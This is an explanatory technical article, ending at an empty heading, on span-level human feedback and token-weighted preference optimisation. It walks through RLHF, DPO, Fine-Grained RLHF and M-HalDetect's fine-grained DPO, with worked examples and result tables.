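# Span-level human feedback and token-weighted preference optimisation

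## How preference training spreads one verdict over a whole answer

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. People usually read two answers that a language model has written to the same prompt and pick one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. The dataset records the choice but not the reason for it, so an answer rejected for a wrong date in the first line is recorded the same way as one rejected for a rambling last paragraph.

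In span-level feedback, a judge marks continuous stretches of an answer, called spans, as good or wrong, rather than judging the answer as a whole. Each span is made up of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a training method can treat the tokens in a marked span differently from those around it. Token-weighted preference optimisation does this by giving each token its own weight in the training objective. The marks may come from people or from a model that checks the claims in the answer, and some methods compute the weights without any marks.

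### The probability of a response

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. It generates a response by picking one token, appending it and repeating the step. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the answer has probability 0.16.

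Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, here −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.22 = −1.83. Each token contributes one term, so a training method can handle the terms separately.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward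 model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher.

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B). Here r is a response's score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training picks the scores that make the judges' recorded choices most probable.

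In the reinforcement learning step, the model in training is called the policy, and the reference model is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. This penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that classic RLHF applies the learned reward, a single score for the whole answer, only at the token that ends the response. Every earlier token gets just the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Deciding which parts of a response earned its reward is the problem of credit assignment. PPO handles it with a value model, a network that estimates from a partial answer how much reward is still to come. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*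 (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts this token-level credit among RLHF's advantages. But the value model has to infer the credit from whole-answer scores, without the judge's reasons for them.

Models still learn a good deal from verdicts on whole answers. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Such content is one form of hallucination, the general term for material that is false or unsupported by the image, document or facts it is meant to reflect. The case for span marks therefore depends on their improving a method that already works.

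### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective and use a known result: for any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against drift is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

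where x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy and the reference model alone. For a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected, it is

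L = −log σ(m), with m = β × (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response).

The log-ratio of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and becomes positive for responses that the policy now makes more probable. Because the log-ratio measures only this change, a bland answer does not get a higher value for having been probable from the start.

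A smaller constant β lets the policy move further from the reference model before the updates shrink. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of each update, contains the factor σ(−m). This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly. With β at 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 before the factor falls to about 0.12. With β at 0.01, they must differ by 200.

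The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, a weakness that matters for the methods that follow. Log-ratios of +10 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one give the same loss as −5 and −25, though in the second case the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training. Researchers call this drop in probability likelihood displacement. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues argue that some of it is to be expected because developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, and the average log-ratio of those responses must then fall.

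### The same verdict on every token

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, its log-ratio is a sum as well. Write a_t for the log-ratio of token t:

a_t = log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens) − log π_ref(token t | prompt and earlier tokens).

The DPO margin then becomes

m = β × (sum of a_t over the chosen response − sum of a_t over the rejected response).

Direct preference optimisation multiplies each token's term by the same factor β, then adds the terms for the chosen response and subtracts those for the rejected one. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weight of 1 on every term.

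Rejected answers are rarely wrong throughout. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) observe in *GAW-PO* that they may contain valid facts, correct intermediate calculations and suitable formatting. Often only a small share of the tokens is at fault, but DPO lowers the probability of the good tokens along with the bad. Xiao and colleagues note that when a long chain of reasoning contains one mistake, the penalty falls on the entire output.

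Some direct evidence suggests that the grounds for a verdict are spread unevenly across an answer. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 very frequent token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences from Anthropic. They then had a fixed reward model rank a held-out sample of answer pairs, both complete and with some tokens removed. Its ranking agreed with the human choice 67.8% of the time with complete answers, 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed, 56.7% with the same number of tokens removed at random, and 51.7%, close to chance, with only the frequent tokens left. Text with missing tokens is unusual input for a reward model, so the absolute figures mean little, but the ordering is hard to explain if every token carries an equal share of the preference.

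The picture of one verdict stamped equally on every token needs three corrections, though.

The same factor pushes some tokens harder than others, because the push also depends on the probability the model already gives each token. If that probability is p, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the raw scores behind the model's probabilities has a total size of 2(1 − p), a result that Dutulescu and colleagues use in building their weights. The size is 0.02 for a token at 99% and 1.6 for one at 20%, an eightyfold difference under the same β.

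If both responses open with the same words, those tokens have the same log-ratios and gradients on both sides, so they cancel in the subtraction. After the first difference, the contexts are no longer the same, so a word that appears later in both responses doesn't cancel exactly.

DPO can learn some credit assignment from whole-answer verdicts alone. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and planted two errors in it, a salary offer of "250k" and a "management position". The per-token values β × a_t changed mainly at the planted errors. This is probably because training averages over thousands of pairs, in which harmless words appear about equally often in preferred and rejected summaries, while errors appear mostly in rejected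 ones. The paper presents the result as a qualitative observation that needs larger study. Still, it means that span marks have to improve on a method that can find some errors without them, given enough pairs.

### A weight for each token

The general weighted loss puts a token weight w_t in front of each log-ratio:

L = −log σ(m_w), with m_w = β × (sum of w_t · a_t over the chosen response − sum of w_t · a_t over the rejected response).

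Training treats the weights as constants, so they pass straight into the gradient:

∇L = −β · σ(−m_w) × (sum of w_t ∇log π(token t) over the chosen response − sum of w_t ∇log π(token t) over the rejected response).

Training pushes each rejected token down in proportion to β times w_t, and the factor σ(−m_w) is the same for the whole pair. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting a token's weight to 0 masks it, which removes it from the loss. The weighted version may not keep DPO's theoretical justification, since Huang and colleagues derive only a "near-optimal" policy for it.

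*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that several earlier variants of DPO fit this form. When every token has a weight of 1, a response's total weight equals its length. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so the policy can learn to widen the margin by writing longer responses rather than better ones. SimPO, which also drops the reference model, divides each weight by the response's length. SamPO counts only a random sample of the longer response's tokens, and LDDPO gives less weight to the part of the longer response that extends past the shorter one's length. All three methods correct the total weight, but none uses a token's meaning to decide how much weight it deserves.

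For example, someone asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The chosen answer is "The bridge opened to traffic in 1937" and has a total log-ratio of 0.5. The rejected answer is "It opened in 1957." If the year counts as one token, this answer has five, with log-ratios 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and −0.1. Beta is 0.1.

With every weight at 1, the rejected log-ratios also add up to 0.5. The margin is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and σ(0) is 0.5. Each rejected token gets the coefficient 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so "It", "opened", "in" and the full stop get the same coefficient as the wrong year.

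If the fourth token, the wrong year, has weight 1 and the other four have weight 0, the rejected side contributes only 0.3. The margin is then 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.02, and σ(−0.02) is about 0.495. The wrong year gets a coefficient of about 0.0495, and the other tokens get 0.

The push on the year has hardly changed, but the total on the rejected side has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0495. A mask of this kind therefore concentrates the penalty on the error and also makes the total penalty much smaller. A fair control would spread a similar total evenly. Giving all five tokens a weight of 0.2 yields about 0.0098 each, or 0.049 altogether. If a model trained that way did as well as the masked one, placing the weight on the error would have added no benefit.

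Later tokens still depend on a masked token, and training can still change its probability, because all tokens share the model's parameters. Saini and colleagues stress both points about their own method, which masks the most frequent kinds of token in both answers of every pair. They also note that masking alters the factor σ(−m_w), as it did slightly in the bridge example, and so changes how strongly the pair updates the remaining tokens. Although their mask takes no account of meaning, it raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 (a benchmark on which another model judges the answers) from 49.7% with DPO to 52.8%.

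Applying weights to only one answer also affects the tokens both answers share. If both had begun "It opened in", those three tokens would cancel under ordinary DPO. But if they were masked only in the rejected answer, nothing would offset the chosen answer's upward push on their probability.

### Five uses of a mark

A token weight is one of several things that a mark can become. Suppose a judge has marked "1957" as wrong.

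| Use of the mark | What training does with it |
| --- | --- |
| Reward | Reinforcement learning gives a negative reward at "1957", where it would otherwise have only a score at the end of the answer |
| Sign | The update pushes "1957" down and pushes the correct words of the same answer up |
| Mask | The loss leaves out some tokens, for instance the correct words of a rejected answer |
| Weight | The log-ratio of "1957" counts for more than those of its neighbours |
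| Instruction to rewrite | A person or a model replaces "1957" with "1937", and the old and new answers form a preference pair |

Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers, far more than people can mark, so using marks as rewards generally means training a model to predict them. A weight between 0 and 1 can only reduce the penalty on a correct word in a rejected answer. Encouraging the word requires a value that can change sign, which in the weighted loss would mean a negative w_t on the rejected side.

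Rewriting changes the data and leaves the loss as it is. If the new pair is "It opened in 1937." against "It opened in 1957.", the first three tokens cancel under ordinary DPO, and most of the training signal falls on the year without anyone choosing a weight. But someone has to do the rewriting, and Li and colleagues criticise one such method for relying heavily on an external reviser. Likelihood displacement is also a particular problem for pairs that differ in only a few tokens, according to earlier work that Dutulescu and colleagues review.

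### Data, weighting and saying less

A study of span marks will often report one improvement that could have three different causes.

Span-level feedback may yield better data, because annotators who mark errors often correct them too. Whatever the loss, a model can learn more from an answer paired with its careful correction than from two answers sampled from a model. Comparing ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs with ordinary DPO on the sampled pairs measures this effect.

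The weighting may help, but testing that requires training on the same pairs with and without the weights. Preferably, another run would use uniform or shuffled weights with the same total, for the reason the bridge example showed.

The model may also learn to say less. Lowering the probability of "1957" does not determine where that probability goes. Some may go to "1937", and some to "the last century" or to an answer that omits the date. If a model used to make ten claims about a picture, two of them false, and now makes five with one false, it has halved its errors per answer, but the same share of its claims is false. A hallucination score should therefore be reported with a measure of informativeness, meaning how much useful content the answers keep.

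## Fine-Grained RLHF: marked errors as separate rewards (2023)

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for language models by using marks as rewards in reinforcement learning. They kept the usual stages of RLHF but replaced the single reward model with three, one for each type of error. They called the method Fine-Grained RLHF and released the marks as a dataset, QA-Feedback.

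### The task and the marks

The model has to answer ambiguous factual questions using a few Wikipedia passages. One example is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year, so a good answer covers both. The questions come from ASQA, an older dataset whose human-written answers average about 65 words. Wu and colleagues divided the questions into 3,853 for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

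The researchers first fine-tuned T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, on human answers to 1,000 of the training questions. The model then answered the remaining training and development questions, and 15 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked the errors in one answer to each question.

| Error type | What the worker marked | Text that received the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
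| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | The words at fault | The sub-sentence, which ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of the sentence |
| False or unverifiable fact | The words at fault | The sentence |
| Missing information | The passage sentences that the answer should have used | The whole answer |

The labels cover more text than the marks because two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence had a relevance error, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error. Workers checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant or repetitive, which partly explains why factual errors made up only 24% of the marked spans.

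Workers took about six minutes per question to mark and correct an answer. They took about the same time to rank four answers in the ordinary way, judging all six pairings. The same money therefore bought either one marked and corrected answer or six comparisons.

### From marks to rewards

The relevance model takes the question and answer as input and classifies each sub-sentence as containing an error or not. In its training data, a sub-sentence counts as an error if a marked span overlaps it, though Wu and colleagues ignored spans shorter than five words, most of which carried little information or came from overly strict marking. The factuality model classifies sentences in the same way, but also takes the passages as input. Wu and colleagues excluded sentences with only a relevance error from its training because nobody had checked their facts. Both models give a reward of +1 for "no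 error" and −1 for "error".

Completeness needs a score for the whole answer. Wu and colleagues used the workers' corrected answers to identify the passage sentences that a good answer draws on. They then sampled four new answers per question and trained the completeness model to prefer the answer in each pair that missed less of this material.

The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model ordered 70.9% of its pairs correctly, while a reward model trained on the workers' overall preferences ordered 57.2% correctly, not far above chance. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that overall quality is vaguer and more subjective. The gap may exaggerate that difference, because an overlap rule produced the completeness pairs, and a rule is easier to learn than human judgement.

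During reinforcement learning, each reward falls on the last token of the text it judges. The reward for token t is

r_t = (sum of w_k · R_k over all pieces of text that end at t) − β log [π(token t) / π_ref(token t)],

where R_k is the reward from model k and w_k is its weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

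Suppose the policy answers the question about the Golden Gate Bridge with "It opened in 1957, in May. It is red." The year is wrong, the month is right, and the colour is correct but irrelevant. If the completeness score is −1, the rewards before the drift penalty are as follows.

| | It | opened | in | 1957 | , | in | May | . | It | is | red | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
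| Relevance (× 0.3) | | | | | +1 | | | +1 | | | | −1 |
| Factuality (× 0.5) | | | | | | | | −1 | | | | +1 |
| Completeness (× 0.3) | | | | | | | | | | | | −1 |
| Total reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

These rewards would cancel to zero if they were added together at the end of the answer, but applying them separately penalises the first full stop. "1957" still has no reward of its own, and the penalty for it comes four tokens later.

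### How PPO uses the rewards

PPO relies on its value model, which estimates the reward still to come, to carry that penalty back to the year. If V is that estimate and later rewards count in full, the surprise at token t is

δ_t = r_t + V(text including t) − V(text before t).

The advantage, the signed number that says how strongly to make the token more or less likely, adds up this surprise and later ones with shrinking weights:

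A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for Fine-Grained RLHF. In the bridge example, suppose the policy gets the year right half the time. With the right year, the first full stop would earn +0.8 instead of −0.2, so just before the year, the remaining reward is either 1.0 or 0. A well-trained value model estimates 0.5. Once the policy writes "1957", the estimate drops to 0 and the surprise is −0.5. If the value model predicts the rest correctly, the advantage is −0.5 for "1957" and 0 for "May". The word "in" before the year gets −0.475, but it gets +0.475 in answers with the right year, so the two cancel over many samples.

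If the value model always predicts zero, the same formula gives about +0.06 for "1957" and about −0.27 for "May", so PPO would encourage the wrong year and discourage the correct month. Sentence-level marks narrow the error down to one sentence, but the value model still has to locate it within that sentence.

PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. It reuses each batch of answers for several updates, so it needs a limit on how far the policy can move. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method, which clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to remove the incentive to move it outside a narrow band around 1.

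### The toxicity experiment

Wu and colleagues also tested the timing of rewards, without collecting new marks. They trained GPT-2 large on prompts that tend to make GPT-2 produce toxic text. Perspective, an existing tool, scored toxicity from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity of the text once the sentence was added.

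When the sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving a constant minus the toxicity of the full text. Both versions therefore gave the same total reward, up to a constant, but at different times.

The test scored the most toxic of four samples for each prompt and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell in fewer training steps and the text stayed more fluent. This is good evidence for giving rewards earlier, though Perspective served as both the reward and the test, the texts had at most 48 tokens, and the two versions ended up with different drift penalties after the same search for good settings.

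### Results on question answering

On the test questions, Fine-Grained RLHF scored best or tied for best on every automatic measure, including ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human-written answer.

| Training | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | ROUGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 human answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
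| All human answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| 1,000 human answers, then ordinary RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| 1,000 human answers, then Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The error and completeness figures come from the same reward models that Fine-Grained RLHF was trained against, so the human evaluation is stronger evidence. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer factual errors in its answers than in those of any other system. They judged its answers more complete than those of ordinary RLHF in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. On overall quality, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and those of ordinary RLHF in 24.5%. This difference, about 61 answers to 49, could easily be due to chance.

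The model did not get these results by saying less. On the development questions, its average answer length rose from 96.7 to 101.8.

It is harder to tell what the placement of the rewards contributed, because Fine-Grained RLHF and ordinary RLHF also differed in what workers judged and in the number of reward models. None of the systems compared was trained on the sum of the three rewards given at the end of the output, so only the toxicity experiment isolates the effect of placement.

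### Changing the mix of rewards

Wu and colleagues then varied the relevance weight and left the other two alone.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

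The reward formula may explain why length changed so much. A true but irrelevant sentence with no comma gains 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight, for a net reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 in the three settings, before the drift penalty and any change in completeness. Padding therefore increases the reward in all three settings, and does so most when the relevance weight is lowest.

Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance model, average length on the development questions rose to 179.3, as the policy copied long stretches of the passages. The average length fell to 78.1 when the factuality model was removed. The policy then tended to answer directly without using the passages, and the share of sentences without factual errors dropped from 82.5% to 64.0%.

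Longer answers looked more factual here, although the usual worry is about models that say less. Workers marked more than 80% of the factual errors in the direct answer to the question, while the background material was often copied from the passages and so was unlikely to contain errors. Adding copied sentences raises the share of correct sentences without fixing any errors.

### Minimal edits in place of marks

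Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, replaced marking errors with editing the answer. An annotator edits the worse answer in a preference pair, changing only what needs to change. In one example, an answer lists oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edit replaces iron with aluminium and rewrites a later sentence about iron. The words that differ between the two versions serve as the marks. Humans can make the edits, but in the experiments Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, made them.

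Their reward model gives every token a score r_t, and the score of an answer is the average over its tokens. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the edited answer as the preferred one. If both answers have length T and the unchanged tokens have the same scores in each, those tokens cancel, which leaves

L ≈ −log σ[(sum of r_t over new tokens − sum of r_t over replaced tokens) / T].

This raises the scores of the new words and lowers those of the words they replaced. As in DPO, the cancellation is only approximate after the first edit, and edits often change the length of an answer too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the resulting rewards are correct. PPO then uses each token's score as its reward, so a wrong word is penalised where it occurs instead of at the end of the sentence.

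They tested the method on LLaMA-7B in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a test environment that uses language models in place of human judges. It has 10,000 instructions for preference data and 805 for evaluation. The figures are win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003 model.

| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| PPO on edited data, one reward per answer | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
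| PPO on edited data, one reward per token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

Of the 5.1-point gain, 4.7 points came with the edited data alone. Token-level rewards added 0.4, well within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore evidence for better data but provides almost no evidence about placement. Even the data effect is uncertain, because the edits brought in knowledge from a stronger model and Claude also judged the results. The baseline may also have faced different judges from the new models, since Xu and colleagues credit it to AlpacaFarm, where Dubois and colleagues report 46.8% from a pool of 13 simulated judges. Dubois and colleagues also found that PPO lengthens answers and that judges prefer longer ones, but Xu and colleagues report no lengths.

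Token-level rewards may have helped more with training speed. PPO reached its best performance in two hours with them and in four without them, although the edited data could also account for some of the difference.

### What later work kept and dropped

Later studies reused the QA-Feedback dataset. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used it and its reward models to test a multi-objective version of DPO. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the dataset to train T5 models against reward models of varying accuracy, and the moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models. The study graded those language models with reward models that were about 70% to 78% accurate, so the result needs confirmation from human judges.

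Later projects also scored small pieces of text, but mostly without human annotators. *FGAIF* (2024) has separate reward models for wrong objects, attributes and relationships in image descriptions, all trained on labels from AI models. *FoRAG* (2024) relies on automatic fact checks for answers based on web pages. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) and *TLCR* (2024) turn minimal rewrites into token-level rewards for PPO, as Xu and colleagues did. In *TLCR*, GPT-4 makes the edits, and a classifier trained on them uses its confidence to set a reward between −1 and +1 for each token.

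Cost was a large part of the reason. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, describes the studies that used human marking as an early proof of concept and argues that such labour-intensive annotation cannot scale to the amounts of data developers now use. The alternative is to learn token-level rewards from ordinary preferences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were already doing this in the same year as QA-Feedback, in *Preference-Grounded Token-Level Guidance for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Nikulkov's version trains a reward model to predict, at every token, the score that the finished answer will get. On a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, it averaged 44.9, against 78.3 for a much larger model trained on labels for individual steps. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but detailed labels still seem useful for this task.

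Smaller units don't always work better, either. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Phi3-mini with PPO, giving rewards to units of text of different sizes. All the rewards were learned from ordinary preference pairs. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate was 31.3% with one reward per answer, 32.8% with one per sentence, 34.0% with one per short phrase and 27.2% with one per token. With two other starting models, token rewards beat whole-answer rewards, but phrase rewards again did best. Yin and colleagues argue that a token is often only a fragment of a word, too small to judge before the rest has appeared.

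Some researchers dropped the reward model as well and trained directly on the marks, as the M-HalDetect project did in 2023. But token-level reinforcement learning returned with BALTO in 2026.

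## M-HalDetect: marking true and false parts of image descriptions (2023)

M-HalDetect is a public set of image descriptions in which people marked the true and false parts. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) trained a model directly on these marks, without reinforcement learning or preference pairs. They did the work at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and first circulated it in 2023.

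The model was InstructBLIP, which generates text from an image and a question. Image descriptions are well suited to span marks because each contains many small claims that an annotator can check against the picture, and true and false claims often appear in the same sentence.

### The data

Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 photographs from the validation set of COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They avoided the rest of COCO because many models have trained on it and might repeat memorised text. InstructBLIP generated four descriptions of each photograph at temperature 1, sampling tokens with some randomness instead of always picking the most probable one. Of the 16,000 descriptions, 12,800 went into the training set and 3,200 into the development set.

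Ten annotators marked the descriptions after passing a training course that required at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. They saw a photograph with its four descriptions and labelled spans within the sentences.

| Label | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate | Objects, attributes and relationships that the image supports |
| Inaccurate | Objects that are not there, wrong descriptions, and implausible interpretations |
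| Analysis | Subjective interpretation, such as a remark about the vibrancy of city life |
| Unsure | Cases that the annotator could not decide |

Unmarked words count as accurate. Annotators could skip a few words when a sentence had many spans, and they often skipped punctuation, connecting words and openings such as "The image features". This rule saves effort, but it means that any error an annotator overlooks is labelled accurate.

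### Fine-grained DPO

Ordinary DPO compares two responses to one prompt. Fine-grained DPO (FDPO) instead treats every marked span as a separate training example. For each span, training adds up the log-ratios of its tokens, given the image, the prompt and the earlier text. The label then decides how the loss uses this sum, r:

- accurate: L = −log σ(βr)
- inaccurate: L = −log σ(−βr)
- any other label: no loss.

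The loss falls as the model makes accurate spans more probable, and inaccurate spans less probable, than they were under the reference model. The published formula gives ignored spans a value of minus infinity, which would make their loss infinite. Plus infinity would give the zero loss needed to match the accompanying text. Because the spans do not overlap, a single pass of the model over a description gives the losses for all its spans.

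Suppose a photograph shows a red bus at an empty kerb, and the model writes "A red bus is parked beside two cyclists." The annotator marks "A red bus is parked" as accurate and "beside two cyclists" as inaccurate. Gunjal and colleagues set β to 0.5. The last column below gives the coefficient on the gradient of each token's log-probability, which is positive for tokens that training makes more probable.

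| Stage | Span | Log-ratio r | Loss | Push on each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A red bus is parked | 0 | 0.69 | +0.25 |
| Start | beside two cyclists | 0 | 0.69 | −0.25 |
| Later | A red bus is parked | +0.4 | 0.60 | +0.22 |
| Later | beside two cyclists | −2 | 0.31 | −0.13 |

The marks give true and false spans opposite signs in the training loss and mask out the other spans. Mask-DPO later masked whole sentences in paired text answers.

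Each span also has its own σ factor, whereas all the tokens of a DPO pair share one. In the example, the push on the false span has almost halved, while the push on the true span has barely changed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain why this fading matters in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They studied a loss that matches FDPO's loss for inaccurate spans, up to a constant factor, as a way to make models forget training data. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, keeps pushing down the log-probability of unwanted text just as hard, and in their experiments it soon made a language model produce gibberish. With the fading loss, the model stayed usable for much longer. In FDPO, once a false span has become about 55 times less probable, the factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, so further training has little effect on the span.

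Without pairs, there is no second reward to subtract, so the constant Z(x) does not cancel. The loss therefore has the same form as DPO's but lacks its theoretical justification.

This training also has a practical drawback, because the model learns each span as a continuation of the text before it, including any false text. For example, if a description falsely mentions two cyclists and then says "The bus has large windows", training makes that sentence more likely after the false mention, a context that should become rare if training succeeds.

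Gunjal and colleagues updated only InstructBLIP's final layer, which produces token probabilities, and the module that passes image information to the language model. Early attempts to train the whole language model were unstable and prone to overfitting.

### Selection with a reward model

Gunjal and colleagues also trained reward models on the same marks and used them to choose among finished descriptions. In this method, called best-of-n sampling, InstructBLIP writes n descriptions of an image and the one with the best score is kept. The method does not change InstructBLIP itself.

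The reward model is a copy of InstructBLIP that classifies each sentence as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. In its training data, a sentence is labelled inaccurate if any span in it is marked inaccurate or unsure. It classified 71.4% of sentences correctly. A version that classified spans reached 77.2%, but it needed to be given the boundaries of each span, so it could not score new text.

A simpler two-class model counted analysis as accurate and gave subjective remarks very high scores. Using it to select descriptions would have favoured those with more commentary and fewer facts, so Gunjal and colleagues used the three-class model.

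The reward model also worked on text from other models. Using it to choose the best of 16 descriptions raised the truthful share of LLaVA's content from 80.5% to 83.4%, and that of mPLUG-OWL's from 47.6% to 70.7%. (The abstract reports a 57% cut in hallucination for mPLUG-OWL, but these figures give 44%.) *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) accordingly lists M-HalDetect among hallucination detectors. Later detection datasets are larger and have finer labels. *HalLoc* (2025), for example, has 155,000 samples with labels on individual tokens.

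### Results on 50 images

For the main test, Gunjal and colleagues had people mark new descriptions of 50 other COCO images under the same instructions. The score is the share of words not marked inaccurate, leaving out words marked as analysis.

| Method | Temperature | Truthful content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | 0 | 71% |
| FDPO, ignoring analysis | 0 | 83% |
| FDPO, ignoring analysis | 1 | 75% |
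| FDPO, penalising analysis | 0 | 70% |
| FDPO, penalising analysis | 1 | 58% |
| Best of 16 descriptions | sampled | 82% |
| Best of 64 descriptions | sampled | 87% |
| Worst of 64 descriptions | sampled | 53% |

The main result, a 41% cut in hallucination from 29% of the descriptive words to 17%, holds only at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the trained model got 25% of these words wrong, 14% fewer than the original model at temperature 0. That comparison puts FDPO at a disadvantage because random sampling normally produces more errors, but the table has no figure for the original model at temperature 1.

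FDPO at temperature 0 did about as well as the best of 16 descriptions. The one-point difference between them means little with 50 images. The best of 64 did better, cutting hallucination by 55%. But selection requires the model to write 16 or 64 descriptions for every one it returns, while FDPO needs extra computation only once, during training.

These comparisons show that the marks are useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from placing the signal on spans. One useful control would have been ordinary DPO on pairs drawn from each image's four descriptions, ranked by their share of accurate words. Another would have been fine-tuning on the accurate spans alone, which would show how much the penalty on false spans adds.

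### Penalising the closing sentence

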